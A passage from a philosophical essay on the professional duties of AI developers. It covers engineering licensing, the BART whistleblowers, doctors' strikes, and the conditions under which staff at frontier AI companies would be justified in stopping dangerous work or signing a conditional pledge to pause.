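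But Karl was free to carry on only because the risk was moderate and disputed. If the evidence of danger became strong enough, he would have to stop too. Someone else's special obligation does not excuse people from their own general duties.

A focus on individuals may also hide the responsibility of firms. Ladd thought that codes divert attention from what a profession as a whole does to society. Open Textbooks cites the disciplinary tribunal of Puerto Rico's engineering association, which concentrates more on individual offences, such as bribery and conflicts of interest, than on the profession's influence on how people use technology. At Nadia's company, people could argue for weeks about whether she should have signed the report without asking who cut the testing from ten days to three. Fielder (1981), in *Collective Responsibility in Engineering*, observes that most engineers work for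 organisations, which greatly limits their ability to exercise collective responsibility. The same is true of most AI developers, who don't set budgets or release dates.

This is a good reason not to let firms pass their duties down to their staff, but it doesn't show that the staff have no duties. If a company cuts the tests and an evaluator hides this, both can be fully to blame for what they did. Appealing to general duties doesn't avoid the problem either. The two forum posts appeal only to general duties, and they too tell individual employees to stop rather than telling companies what to change.

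### What commitments settle

People who believe in special obligations reply that general duties are often too vague to act on because they can leave open who has to act, as on Goodin's crowded beach. According to Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7*, responsibility in institutions can be so diffuse that nobody feels it, even when everyone has a well-defined role. Lying is wrong however many people are involved, but it is much less clear which of them has to tell an unpleasant truth, and a promise or a job can assign that duty to one of them.

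A commitment can also fix the threshold for acting. Two researchers who agree to stop work "while AI safety lags behind AI capability" could argue for years about whether safety has caught up, whereas Lena only has to find out whether the evaluators have reported. A fixed threshold will sometimes be in the wrong place, as Anthropic decided its own was. But someone who keeps reassessing a disputed risk, and would lose her salary if she stopped, is likely to find reasons to continue.

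Finally, a commitment can settle whom a person answers to. People owe everyone an equal duty not to harm them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so it can be hard to say who should call on a particular person to fulfil it. Lena made her promise to Sam, so he can walk over to her desk and ask why she has started work.

The sceptic can answer that these are reasons to make good commitments but don't show that existing ones are good. A manager could also assign the work of checking, and a law could set the threshold, without anyone making a promise. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a company's vague policy gives each of its engineers a new duty to the public, but a poor one to Sam, who has refused to start work because Lena said she would refuse too.

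## Whether professional duties can exist without a licence

Lena owes Sam something even though neither has a licence, so some special obligations don't need one. Professional duties may be different. People often explain why a doctor owes more than a programmer does by pointing out that a doctor can lose the right to practise. Whether this explains the difference depends on what a licence does.

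### What a licence does

Licensing keeps unqualified people out of an occupation, sets a minimum standard of competence, and lets the state punish practitioners who fall below it. It can also help practitioners refuse bad work, because any replacement the employer hires has to follow the same rules.

Licensing bars unlicensed people from practising, but it doesn't settle what licensed people owe anyone. American states license barbers and electricians as well as physicians, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM, and few people would conclude from this that barbers serve a moral ideal. A better argument for linking licences to duties draws on a view cited in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021), that society grants a profession autonomy as a privilege and its members must work for society's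 benefit in return. If only licensed doctors may treat the sick, patients have nowhere else to go, and doctors plausibly owe them something in return for the monopoly. AI developers have no such monopoly, so they lack this ground for a duty, though they may have others.

Anyone who takes on dangerous work that she can't do properly is acting wrongly, whether or not she has passed a licensing exam. American engineering boards rely on this duty to be competent, because most states license people simply as a "Professional Engineer", whatever their branch. An engineer who has spent her career on drains must judge for herself whether she can design a bridge, and the state can punish her afterwards if she misjudges it.

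Discipline also presupposes a duty, since a board can only punish someone for breaching one. But if Davis is right that a code nobody follows binds nobody, a board that gets engineers to follow their code helps keep it binding. Licensing can also create new legal duties. When an ACM task force looked into the matter in 2001, American courts were refusing to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. A programmer whose careless code injured a hospital patient had still wronged the patient, whether or not the patient could sue for malpractice.

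If a state repealed its medical licensing law, a doctor would still have a duty to keep the secrets her patients had already told her, because they had confided in her as a doctor. Moral arguments for licensing also usually start from obligations that professionals already have. *Software Engineering as a Profession*, for example, argues that software engineers should have licences because of the obligations that professionals have to society. If those obligations are the reason for introducing a licence, they can't have come from it.

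### Engineers who work without one

Most American engineers have no licence, so they are a good test of whether professional duties can exist without one. Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907, after a state official grew tired of inaccurate irrigation maps, and by 1950 every state had one. From 1940, however, industrial companies pressed for exemptions for their own employees, known as the industrial exemption, arguing among other things that the companies were already liable for their products. Swenty and Swenty (2023) report in *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* that by 1978 only about 30% of the country's million or so engineers had a licence. They read the laws in force in January 2023 and found that 38 states exempted manufacturing engineers, 38 exempted people in the defence, space or aerospace sectors,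 and 15 exempted those in research and development.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants states to abolish these exemptions. Its position statement *Licensure Exemptions*, last revised in 2023, says that exempt engineers are "not subject to the same legal and ethical requirements" as licensed ones. This is true of the legal requirements, and of the ethical ones if NSPE means rules that a state board can enforce, as other parts of the statement suggest. But it would be strange if an engineer who designs brakes for a car manufacturer owed drivers less care than one who signs the plans for a car park. Arkansas had three exemptions and Virginia had 26, so an engineer who moved from Arkansas to Virginia might no longer need a licence, but she would still owe the same care to the people who use her machines.

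Exemptions from licensing may still be dangerous. Swenty and Swenty consider them a significant factor in several disasters, including the loss of Challenger and a 2018 gas explosion in Massachusetts that killed one person and injured 21. Massachusetts responded by ending the exemption for engineers who work for gas companies. The claim about Challenger is debatable. Fear of losing a licence might have helped Robert Lund stand by his engineers' advice, but it wouldn't have given him any new information.

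### The BART engineers

Three engineers at the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART) acted on a professional duty and found that it gave them little protection. BART was building a commuter railway around San Francisco, and a contractor, Westinghouse, was supplying an automatic train control system. Unger reconstructs the case in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* from more than 40 letters, memos, news articles and reports. He didn't interview the participants, and BART refused to explain its side, so some details remain unclear.

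Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had been writing memos about the control system since 1969. In one report he predicted that once the whole railway was running, the system would fail and stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, got vague answers to his own memos and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, thought that nobody was properly supervising the installation and testing of the equipment. His managers didn't respond to his concerns.

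Late in 1971 the three engineers took their concerns in confidence to Daniel Helix, a BART board member. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang saw this as a last attempt to get the management's attention and thought the worst thing Helix could do was go public. Helix went to the press. The board held a public meeting in February 1972 and backed the management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Managers then worked out who had talked to Helix. In early March they told the three engineers to resign or be fired. The engineers refused to resign, and BART dismissed them without giving written reasons.

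On 2 October, three weeks after the railway opened to passengers, a short circuit made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train overran the Fremont station, injuring several people. Independent studies, including two for the state legislature, broadly confirmed what the engineers had said.

Bruder did have a state licence, but it didn't save his job. He also belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers and had telephoned its president for help before the board met. The society investigated, concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and sent the State Senate a report that led to an official inquiry into the railway. It considered going to court for them but never did. In November some of its officers, including the same president, accused the local chapter of breaking an ethics rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board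 rejected the charge and commended the chapter. Soon afterwards the society ended its involvement, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms managing the project, according to Unger's encyclopedia entry *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*.

An IEEE committee published Unger's account in September 1973 and then asked the IEEE's directors to support the three engineers, who were suing BART for $885,000. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a friend-of-the-court brief. It urged the court to find that an engineer's employment contract contains an implied term that she will protect public safety, but took no position on the facts of the case. An employer who dismissed her for honestly trying to protect the public would then breach the contract. On this argument, the term comes from the engineer's ethical obligation and applies whether or not she has a licence.

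Shortly afterwards BART offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000. The engineers were short of money and worried about losing, partly because they had falsely told management that they weren't behind Helix's intervention. They accepted, so the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument. The brief may have encouraged BART to settle, but official studies had also vindicated the engineers by then.

The IEEE could publicise the case and argue in court, but it couldn't get anyone reinstated, and its brief came almost three years after the dismissals. The engineers needed between one and two years to rebuild their careers. In 1978 the IEEE committee gave them an award and $750 each, and the IEEE set up a procedure for members to ask for help if they suffered for following the principles of its code. A professional society without licensing powers can evidently help its members, though it may be slow.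 Whether the three had a duty to speak up is a separate question from how well anyone protected them. Unger judges all of them by the same engineering code, and he doesn't excuse or criticise anyone for lacking a licence.

### The replacement problem

BART dismissed three engineers in March and still opened its railway in September. An AI company can likewise carry on without a developer who objects, and Strümke and her colleagues think this is a large part of why ethical guidelines have achieved so little. They imagine a company whose developers discover that the hiring tool they are building discriminates against minorities, and that correcting this may make it perform worse. The developers tell their managers, who are indifferent and may threaten to replace them. At conferences, developers often ask the three researchers whether to risk their jobs in such situations.

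Strümke and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because they would lose too much. The developer would like AI to be ethical because she has to live with it too, but her main concern is keeping her job.

Her refusal may also achieve very little. Suppose a company asks *n* qualified people in turn to do the work, and each independently refuses with probability *q*. The chance that they all refuse is *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 99%, that chance is about 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred, and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. Real refusals aren't independent, since one may encourage the next. Finding a willing replacement also takes time, and some researchers have rare skills. Still, a code that nearly everyone follows can fail to stop a project if the employer can keep asking.

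None of this shows that the developer may do the work. Strümke and colleagues describe her as choosing between her job and "doing the right thing", so they assume that refusing is right. They want to make refusal less damaging to her and more effective.

Strümke and colleagues propose making AI development a single profession, modelled on medicine. Everyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems would need a licence, and national organisations would keep registers of developers and maintain a shared code. A developer who broke the code could lose her licence. An employer would gain little by replacing someone who refused to break it, because the replacement would have just as much to lose. Strümke and colleagues don't think putting an ethicist in each development team would work as well, because the ethicist is also an employee and faces the same dilemma.

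Licensing might work within one country, but AI companies recruit all over the world. A surgeon usually has to be in the same room as her patient, so a country that licenses surgeons controls nearly all the surgery performed there, whereas a model trained in one country can serve users in another. Strümke and colleagues propose certifying developers nationally on the basis of values that apply everywhere, and they note that medical associations designed their codes not to depend on any one country's laws. Such a code could apply across borders, but the threat of losing a licence, which is supposed to solve the replacement problem, would have no force abroad unless other countries honoured it. They also hope that companies will stop undercutting one another on ethics once none of them can find developers willing to do unethical work. A single country outside the scheme with enough skilled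 people would be enough to prevent that.

A government could solve part of this problem by regulating what companies sell. It could require a licensed developer's signature on any model offered to its residents, wherever the company trained it. American states already have a similar rule for buildings and roads. A licensed engineer must approve the designs that go to state agencies, even if unlicensed people worked on them. A signature rule for models would give a developer in a foreign office some power to refuse. It wouldn't cover a model that the company used only internally, for instance to automate its AI research.

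### Why licensing failed to catch on in software

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, and its board asked the ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society to help define what a licensing exam should test. The ACM decided in May 1999 that licensing was "premature" and wouldn't solve the problems of software quality. In June 2000 it withdrew from its joint committee with the Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. Its two main objections, given in Communications of the ACM, were that the only available licence was the general one for professional engineers, which tested subjects such as fluid mechanics, and that the public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, when nobody yet knew enough to give that assurance. Communications of the ACM also reported that most of the ACM's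 advisory panel feared the ACM's involvement would look like an endorsement and give people false confidence that the field already knew how to keep them safe.

The ACM's later task force agreed unanimously that licences of this kind would be neither practical nor effective for people who write safety-critical software. Almost all of these people worked for companies or governments and would have been exempt. Supporters of licensing replied, also in Communications of the ACM, that it has a good record of helping young fields mature. The ACM never suggested that software engineers had no special responsibilities, and it wrote in the statement explaining its withdrawal that "a field does not need licensing to be a profession."

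The IEEE supported licensing software engineers and helped develop a national exam, which candidates could first take in 2013. Phillip Laplante, who chaired the committee that wrote it, had opposed licensing as late as 2005. He changed his mind partly because he read a history of medical licensing and found many of the same disputes in it. Twelve people took the first exam and six passed, he reported in Communications of the ACM. By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings, and NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, decided to end it after April 2019. The April 2017 sitting had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

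Candidates for the software engineering exam first had to pass a general engineering exam, and as Aaron Collins of the IEEE's US licensing committee observes, many competent software engineers lacked the background for it. More importantly, hardly anyone needed the licence. Laplante wrote that licensing was mandatory for certain software engineers in 40 states, but he expected it to affect a very small percentage of the workforce. An official at NCEES told NSPE's magazine that it is hard to get people to take an exam if state boards aren't regulating the field. The software exam's failure is therefore good evidence that people won't seek a licence they don't need, but we can learn little from it about compulsory licensing, which no state ever imposed on software engineers in general.

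### Licensing AI developers

Mittelstadt, who suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems, finds it odd that states license people who provide a public service but not those who build systems to replace them. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, gives the example of city bus drivers. She accepts that a licence could standardise what developers know and help the public trust them. But she thinks the history of software licensing "paints a bleak picture", and the certificates in ethical AI that a few companies offer are short courses that few people take. Of the nine policies she reviews, she expects auditing systems before release and holding people accountable afterwards to achieve the most, but also to be the hardest to adopt.

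Some of the old objections to licensing no longer apply. A legislature could create a licence for AI developers that doesn't require unrelated engineering subjects such as fluid mechanics, and it could make the licence cover company employees. It would still have to decide who counts as an AI developer. Strümke and colleagues admit that this is difficult, since the work draws on many disciplines and companies could claim that their employees aren't AI developers. Licensing only the person who approves a model would make the question easier, but the company would then have one obvious person to pressure.

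The ACM's worry about false assurance applies more strongly to frontier AI than it did to software in 2000. Even Anthropic's own tests are often inconclusive, so a candidate could pass an exam on every published method for evaluating a model and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe. The task force also complained that engineering exams took three years to update, and a three-year-old AI exam would mostly cover obsolete systems. A licence could still hold developers to rules of conduct, such as not signing a misleading report, because explaining those rules doesn't require a mature science.

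On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that regulate AI auditors rather than developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes both. From 1 January 2029, anyone in California will have to register with a state agency before auditing the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A separate voluntary scheme will give some organisations a government credential. Newsom has since ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

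Registration does some of what a licence does, since it controls entry and comes with rules of conduct. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or employment interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. But according to Mondaq, auditors register by listing their qualifications and procedures, not by passing an exam. The laws don't require AI companies to commission an audit to do business in California, although having one may reduce their legal liability.

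Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state can't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework". Nadia, the evaluator whose manager wanted her signature by Friday, evaluates her own employer. She couldn't carry out one of these audits there, and registration wouldn't help her refuse to sign. A registered outside auditor is in a somewhat stronger position because any replacement the company hires must meet the same standards of independence, although the company can still look for the most lenient auditor on the register.

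## When a duty to protect the public justifies stopping work

A registered auditor can turn down a company that wants an easy verdict, but an employee who thinks her company's work has become too dangerous can often only refuse to do it. If her colleagues join her, their refusal will look like a strike. Workers in an ordinary strike refuse together to work so that they can win better pay, conditions or treatment for themselves, whereas people in a safety stoppage refuse some or all of their work, alone or together, to protect outsiders from a danger the work creates. The two also differ in what the workers demand, what would end the stoppage, and whether taking part is a right or a duty.

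### How a safety stoppage differs from an ordinary strike

Strikers refuse to work but still claim a right to their jobs. This can look like special treatment, since a tenant who stops paying rent can't usually insist on keeping the flat. Gourevitch (2016), in *Quitting Work but Not the Job*, replies that workers can leave a particular job but can't leave work altogether. They have to sell their labour to some employer, which makes them easy to exploit, and then submit to the arbitrary authority of managers. A strike temporarily reverses this power relationship.

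The worst-off workers often can't win without coercive tactics such as mass pickets and sit-downs, which interfere with other people's contracts and property. In *The Right to Strike*, Gourevitch (2018) argues that these workers may use such tactics, even illegally, because the laws protecting contract and property help create the oppression they are resisting. In Boston Review, Gourevitch extends this argument to sabotage. Jacobin's *A Radical Defense of the Right to Strike* (2018) cites recent illegal strikes by American teachers that paralysed schools in Chicago, Seattle and across several states.

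This defence fits AI developers poorly. Many of them earn a great deal and could quickly find other work. Some are more dependent than they look, such as researchers on work visas, and if Nadia's manager cut her testing from ten days to three, he used the kind of authority Gourevitch objects to. But a safety stoppage should protect people outside the company, and their claim to protection doesn't depend on how the company treats its engineers. *The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship* offers a more suitable basis, deriving the right to strike from freedom from forced labour, freedom of association and freedom of expression. A researcher has these freedoms regardless of what she earns or who benefits when she uses them, although they don't obviously permit her to occupy the data centre.

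Workers can also protect the public by accident. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred hope that people losing their jobs to AI will press governments to ban frontier research, and so "incidentally" protect humanity. If those people stopped work to save their jobs, that would be an ordinary strike, even if it saved everyone's life. Once someone guaranteed their incomes, they could go back to work even if the models were no safer. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise this weakness and worry that small concessions would defuse the anger their plan relies on.

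When the LessWrong post about the bus urged researchers to refuse capabilities work until safety caught up, a commenter objected that this wouldn't really be a strike. Strikers ordinarily demand something their employer can give, such as higher pay. But these researchers' employer would have no way to bring them back, because capabilities work is their job and safety would surely take years to catch up even if all such work stopped. The commenter concluded that the researchers would in effect be demanding a transfer or quitting. Another participant conceded that the purpose wasn't to win concessions from employers.

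The commenter is right about a refusal that no employer could end. Gourevitch's strikers stop working but keep their jobs, whereas these researchers would in effect have resigned while still holding their positions. The objection doesn't apply to a team that refuses to prepare a release until Nadia gets her seven missing days of testing, because the company could agree to that the same afternoon.

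Strikers may also settle for less than they asked, because the claim is theirs to give up. A union that demanded an 8% raise can accept 5%. Nadia's colleagues can't settle for a bonus, since the people the model might harm would gain nothing from it. They could accept four more days of testing if that were enough to check the two worrying results.

Workers who have a right to strike over pay may choose not to use it, and the public has no grounds for complaint if they don't, but a developer who has a duty to stop work must stop. Her duty doesn't guarantee that she can return to her job. A driver whose boss tells him to dump poison in a river must refuse even if he will lose his job, whether or not the dismissal is legal.

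### Doctors' strikes

Doctors are a useful test because they have a clear special duty, and it seems to forbid them from stopping work. *A deliberative framework to assess the justifiability of strike action in healthcare* (Essex, 2023) quotes one critic who says that people regard the sick and wounded as outside the battlefield even in bitter conflicts. Another critic compares striking doctors to pilots who parachute out and leave their passengers in mid-air. During the junior doctors' strikes of 2016, the body that regulates British doctors urged them to consider how stopping work would affect patients.

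Defenders of these strikes reply that governments and the rest of society also owe the sick a working health system. A strike over dangerous understaffing may protect future patients while doing some harm to current ones. The comparison with pilots is also misleading, because nobody is left to fly the plane if the pilots stop work, whereas senior doctors usually stay on the wards when junior doctors strike.

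Essex discusses Selemogo's stricter conditions, under which health workers may strike only for a just cause, as a last resort, with a likelihood of success and without disproportionate harm to patients. They also need the support of most of their profession and must announce their plans and reasons publicly. Selemogo doesn't count higher pay as a just cause. Essex objects that this would condemn nurses in Zimbabwe who strike because they earn about $30 a month. He requires only that a strike oppose some injustice, unfairness or threat to health, and that its risks be proportionate to what is at stake. These lenient conditions still rule out the 1934 strike by Montreal interns who stopped work because a hospital had hired a Jewish colleague.

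Whether the risks are proportionate depends partly on how many patients die. *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies of deaths in hospital, which covered about 769,000 admissions during strikes and just over a million in comparison periods. It estimated that the risk of death was 9% lower during strikes (relative risk 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.31), but the data are compatible with a risk anywhere from 37% lower to 31% higher.

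This failure to find an effect is weaker than a finding that strikes do no harm. Essex and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence "very low". The results varied so much between studies that an average is a poor guide to any particular strike. Nurses' strikes in New York State raised deaths in hospital by 18.3%, according to one study. During a 2012 strike by English doctors, by contrast, more than 90% of London's hospitals worked normally.

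Even a simple count of deaths can be misleading. During a 2014 strike at a hospital in Mombasa, deaths at the hospital fell by 37.5%, but attendance fell by 67.2%, so the share of patients who died almost doubled. Perhaps only the sickest people still came. Nobody knows how many of those who stayed away died at home.

The most alarming result comes from a hospital whose own staff were not on strike, a type the pooled studies left out. Essex describes a 100-day doctors' strike in Kenya during which the public system had no plan for emergency care. A religious hospital stayed open but had to turn people away, and children who came to it were four to eight times more likely to die than at other times. Essex and colleagues conclude that health workers can strike without increasing patient deaths. That conclusion seems fair for strikes that keep emergency care going, but not for one like Kenya's.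 According to *UK Health Workers’ Experiences of Striking and Not Striking*, the evidence remains mixed, with no clear link between strikes and deaths.

So a doctor's special duty allows some strikes, but it requires her to find out who will look after her patients while she is away.

### When the work is the danger

A doctor's duty to protect people is a reason to keep working, because stopping would leave them less protected. A capabilities researcher has the same duty, but the research may itself create the danger. If it does, the duty is a reason to stop, because stopping would reduce the danger.

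The same reversal happens in medicine. If a surgeon learns that the hospital has been sending her contaminated instruments, her duty to her patients is a reason to stop operating. The principle that the sick are outside the battlefield doesn't justify carrying on. She should still care for a patient whose operation has already begun, and that exception matters for AI companies too.

Some staff at AI developers look after systems already running. They watch for criminals misusing a model, guard its weights against theft and respond when it behaves dangerously. If they walk out, the model keeps running and nobody is watching it. Their work is like that of an emergency department, which the British health service protects during strikes. Staff who are not on strike often cover it, according to *Evaluating the impact of NHS strikes on patient flow through emergency departments*. During a safety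 stoppage, monitoring and security staff should likewise stay at work, or at least stay until competent replacements have been found.

Job titles don't always show who should stay. Nadia protects the public by refusing to clear a new model, but she would endanger people by abandoning her checks on an old one that customers still use. An engineer whose job includes both making the next model more capable and repairing a fault in the current one can refuse the first task and still do the second.

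A security team shouldn't walk out to test whether the company would shut down its models while the team was absent. If the company did, leaving would stop the danger, but a company under pressure to release models quickly may well leave them running.

### What an earlier commitment adds

The danger alone can justify stopping work, and a grave enough danger can require it. When the danger is serious enough to permit stopping but not to require it, an earlier commitment turns the permission into a duty, as Lena's promise to Sam did. The commitment also sets the conditions for stopping in advance and gives Sam standing to complain if Lena carries on when they are met. Setting the conditions in advance protects her employer too, because she can't stop work over a dispute about her bonus and invent a safety reason afterwards.

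A promise to stop work can outweigh a disputed reason to continue, but it can't outweigh other people's need for protection. Suppose a company's whole security team had pledged to walk out if the company released an untested model. Keeping the pledge would leave that model unguarded, so the team should break it and explain why to the people they had promised.

### Conditions for a justified stoppage

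Nobody has to meet a list of conditions before resigning. A person whose next task would expose others to serious unjustified risk must also refuse it, even if she hasn't yet complained to anyone. Conditions are needed for people who stop work, keep a claim to their jobs and ask colleagues to join them. Such a stoppage is justified, I suggest, if

1. the people who stop have evidence of danger that a competent colleague could examine and dispute;
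2. the harm would be serious and would fall on people who haven't agreed to run the risk;
3. they have told those who could remove the danger and given them time to act, unless waiting would itself be dangerous or the attempt is clearly hopeless;
4. the protection they can expect to provide outweighs the harm they will do by stopping;
5. they stop only the work that adds to the danger;
6. they say what event or date will bring them back.

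The evidence for stopping must be something colleagues can check and managers can answer. Nadia can point to two worrying results and seven missing days, which is more than a private feeling of dread. She doesn't have to prove that disaster is coming, because by the time anyone could, stopping might be useless. The problem must also be serious, so that people don't halt a project over a trivial fault, such as a model that writes bad rhymes.

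The requirement to try internal routes is weaker than Selemogo's last-resort condition. A developer has to give her manager a chance to respond, for example by saying that the tests will resume tomorrow, but she doesn't have to appeal to every committee while a dangerous release goes ahead. The three BART engineers did more than this condition requires, since they wrote memos for years before they went to a board member.

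Proportion is the hardest condition to apply, because a stoppage can do harm that the people who stop never see. Customers may lose a useful product, and safety researchers may have to test their ideas on weaker models. Some people oppose a pause now but would support one later, because they expect better evidence of danger and more capable tools for safety research by then, and fear that early alarms will use up the public's patience. That argument supports timing an industry-wide stoppage carefully, but it does little to justify releasing a single undertested model.

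Stopping work is easier to keep proportionate when the scope is narrow. At a panel on mirror biology described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the organisation's adviser Gérard Escher favoured clear, narrow red lines over broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. This advice suits employees even better than governments, because employees have less authority to reorganise an industry.

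Staff who refuse capabilities work can say when they would resume it, which answers the commenter who thought such a refusal was a way of quitting. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes halting a category of work until people can be strongly confident that it is safe, which for some systems might mean halting it permanently. A legislature could reasonably adopt that goal. Staff who adopt it should admit that they may never return to their old jobs, or else choose an earlier end point, such as the completion of a test or a date three months away.

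The list omits two of Selemogo's conditions, majority support and a likelihood of success. Requiring majority support would have kept the BART engineers quiet, although official studies later supported them. The likelihood of success matters to proportion, because a stoppage that can't protect anyone shouldn't burden outsiders much. But a developer doesn't need to expect success before refusing to take part in something wrong.

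### The conditional pledge and mirror life

A stoppage by one company's staff may protect nobody if its rivals carry on. To try to deal with this, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge in May 2026. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier laboratory signed. Organisers would first survey employees of these laboratories about whether they would sign some version of the pledge and what holds them back. If enough of them found a version acceptable, organisers would build a secure website to collect signatures.

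The laboratories tentatively listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The website would publish the number of signers at each without naming the company, so that signers could anticipate the moment and prepare. Organisers would have to verify signers' employment without alerting their employers, and the proposer knows of no risk-free way to do that. A foreign researcher who lost her job might have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. Researchers in China might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.

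The pledge covers all work that advances AI models but exempts safety work, so security staff could keep working. It also has a stated end, though *K* is only a minimum. But the secrecy that protects signers also weakens the promise. Until the condition is met, signers don't know one another's names, so none can ask another whether she still means it. They may also revoke their signatures if their circumstances change. The pledge would start to resemble Lena's promise to Sam only when the names became known.

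The proposer took the idea partly from scientists who gave up trying to create mirror life. A mirror organism would be made of mirror-image versions of natural molecules. At the end of 2024, an international group of scientists warned that developing one would pose an existential risk to humanity (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, several of whom had been trying to create mirror bacteria, now agree that nobody should (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

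According to ECOticias, nearly 100 experts signed a text in February 2025 saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee has since recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

AI researchers could follow the mirror life scientists' example, but their circumstances are different. Mirror bacteria don't exist yet, and by most accounts they have no substantial potential benefits, so the scientists gave up an interesting project rather than a product with millions of customers. They also didn't wait for a fixed number of colleagues at every rival laboratory to join them. The case is good evidence that researchers can turn against their own line of work once they understand its dangers, but much weaker evidence that they would do so with salaries and a commercial race at stake.

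### When to sign: an invented example

A researcher might say that she would stop work if others did, but that they won't. Goodin (2012), in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, argues that other people's unwillingness can excuse her from doing her part in a joint effort, but only if she really would do it if they did theirs. The people involved can't all use one another's unwillingness as an excuse. She can show that her excuse is genuine by pledging to stop if the others do.

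A researcher's duty is harder to determine when a stoppage doesn't need any particular person. Schwenkenbecher distinguishes joint efforts that need everyone available, such as a duet, from those that have more people available than they need. A stoppage by AI researchers is usually the second kind, so each researcher can truthfully say that it could succeed without her.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how Mira might decide whether to stop work. She works on a model whose risk is moderate and disputed, so she may either stop or carry on. If she stopped for three months, she would lose 10 units in pay and prospects. If she stopped alone, her company would pass most of her work to others, and the public would gain 2 units of protection. If 300 researchers stopped together, the public would gain 6,000 units, or 20 per researcher, and the researchers would lose 3,000 in total. The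 pledge takes effect at 300 signatures, and for simplicity it doesn't matter where the signers work.

| Number of others who sign | What Mira's signature changes | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | Nobody stops | 0 |
| Exactly 299 | 300 people stop who otherwise wouldn't | 6,000 − 3,000 = +3,000 |
| 300 or more | One more person stops | 2 − 10 = −8 |

Suppose that signing also costs Mira 1 unit in every case, because someone might leak her name. She thinks there is a 1% chance that exactly 299 others will sign and a 30% chance that 300 or more will. Her expected gain from signing is

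0.01 × 3,000 − 0.30 × 8 − 1 = 26.6.

So Mira should sign, but she shouldn't stop work alone. Nearly all the value of signing comes from the small chance that her signature is decisive. If she put that chance below about one in 900 and left the 30% unchanged, the result would be negative.

A conditional pledge suits her only because stopping means a sacrifice of 10 units, which is more than the 2 units of protection she could provide alone but less than the 20 units per person that a joint stoppage would provide. If she could provide 15 units alone, she would have good reason to stop now instead of waiting for signatures. If rivals would soon make up the lost time, so that the joint stoppage provided only 2,000 units in total, the participants would sacrifice more than they achieved, and she shouldn't sign.

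In the last row of the table, Mira has a reason to let 300 other people make the sacrifice. But if she would keep working even then, she can no longer claim that she does so only because the others won't stop. Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, goes further than Goodin and argues that a person sometimes has a reason to play her part even when the others won't play theirs. This seems most plausible when her part is not to harm someone. If Mira's next task would probably help criminals shut down hospitals, she must refuse it without waiting for 299 signatures.

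The real proposal would be harder to trigger than Mira's because it needs enough signers at every company on the list. If each of seven companies independently had an 80% chance of getting enough signers, there would be about a 21% chance that all seven did.

### Four objections

Many people who worry about AI still think that a stoppage would hand the work to less careful people. Within a company, a willing replacement may take the refuser's place, as the BART engineers' managers showed. The least cautious companies could also catch up while the others waited. One commenter on the pledge proposal estimated that the companies he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. If he was right, a long stoppage at only the most careful companies might do more harm than good. This is a strong objection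 to such a stoppage, but the pledge partly answers it by requiring signers everywhere. The objection also has little force against refusing one inadequately tested release, which delays a company by days and doesn't forfeit its competitive position.

The pledge may also be effective only for a limited time. The commenter who made that estimate also raised the possibility that progress depends more on resources than on researchers, and the proposer agreed that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. If so, willing researchers have a reason to organise soon, but this doesn't justify a lone researcher carrying on with dangerous work.

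Other critics fear that people who stop work will lose their influence inside the company. This is a better argument against resigning than against a stoppage, since someone who stops for three months means to come back. Her manager may exclude her from meetings when she returns, and she should take that into account. But people who stay for the sake of influence have to be willing to risk it at some point, or the public gains nothing from it. If a researcher has good evidence against a release and her manager has ignored her arguments, refusing to work on it may be the most effective thing her position allows her to do.

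A more political objection is that nobody elected these employees, and a few hundred engineers shouldn't decide how much risk a country accepts or which medicines it has to wait for. But nobody elected their chief executives either, and an engineer who refuses to build something doesn't stop voters from deciding that others may build it. "Pacing the Frontier" doesn't claim a right to decide for the public. It says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", in a passage reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

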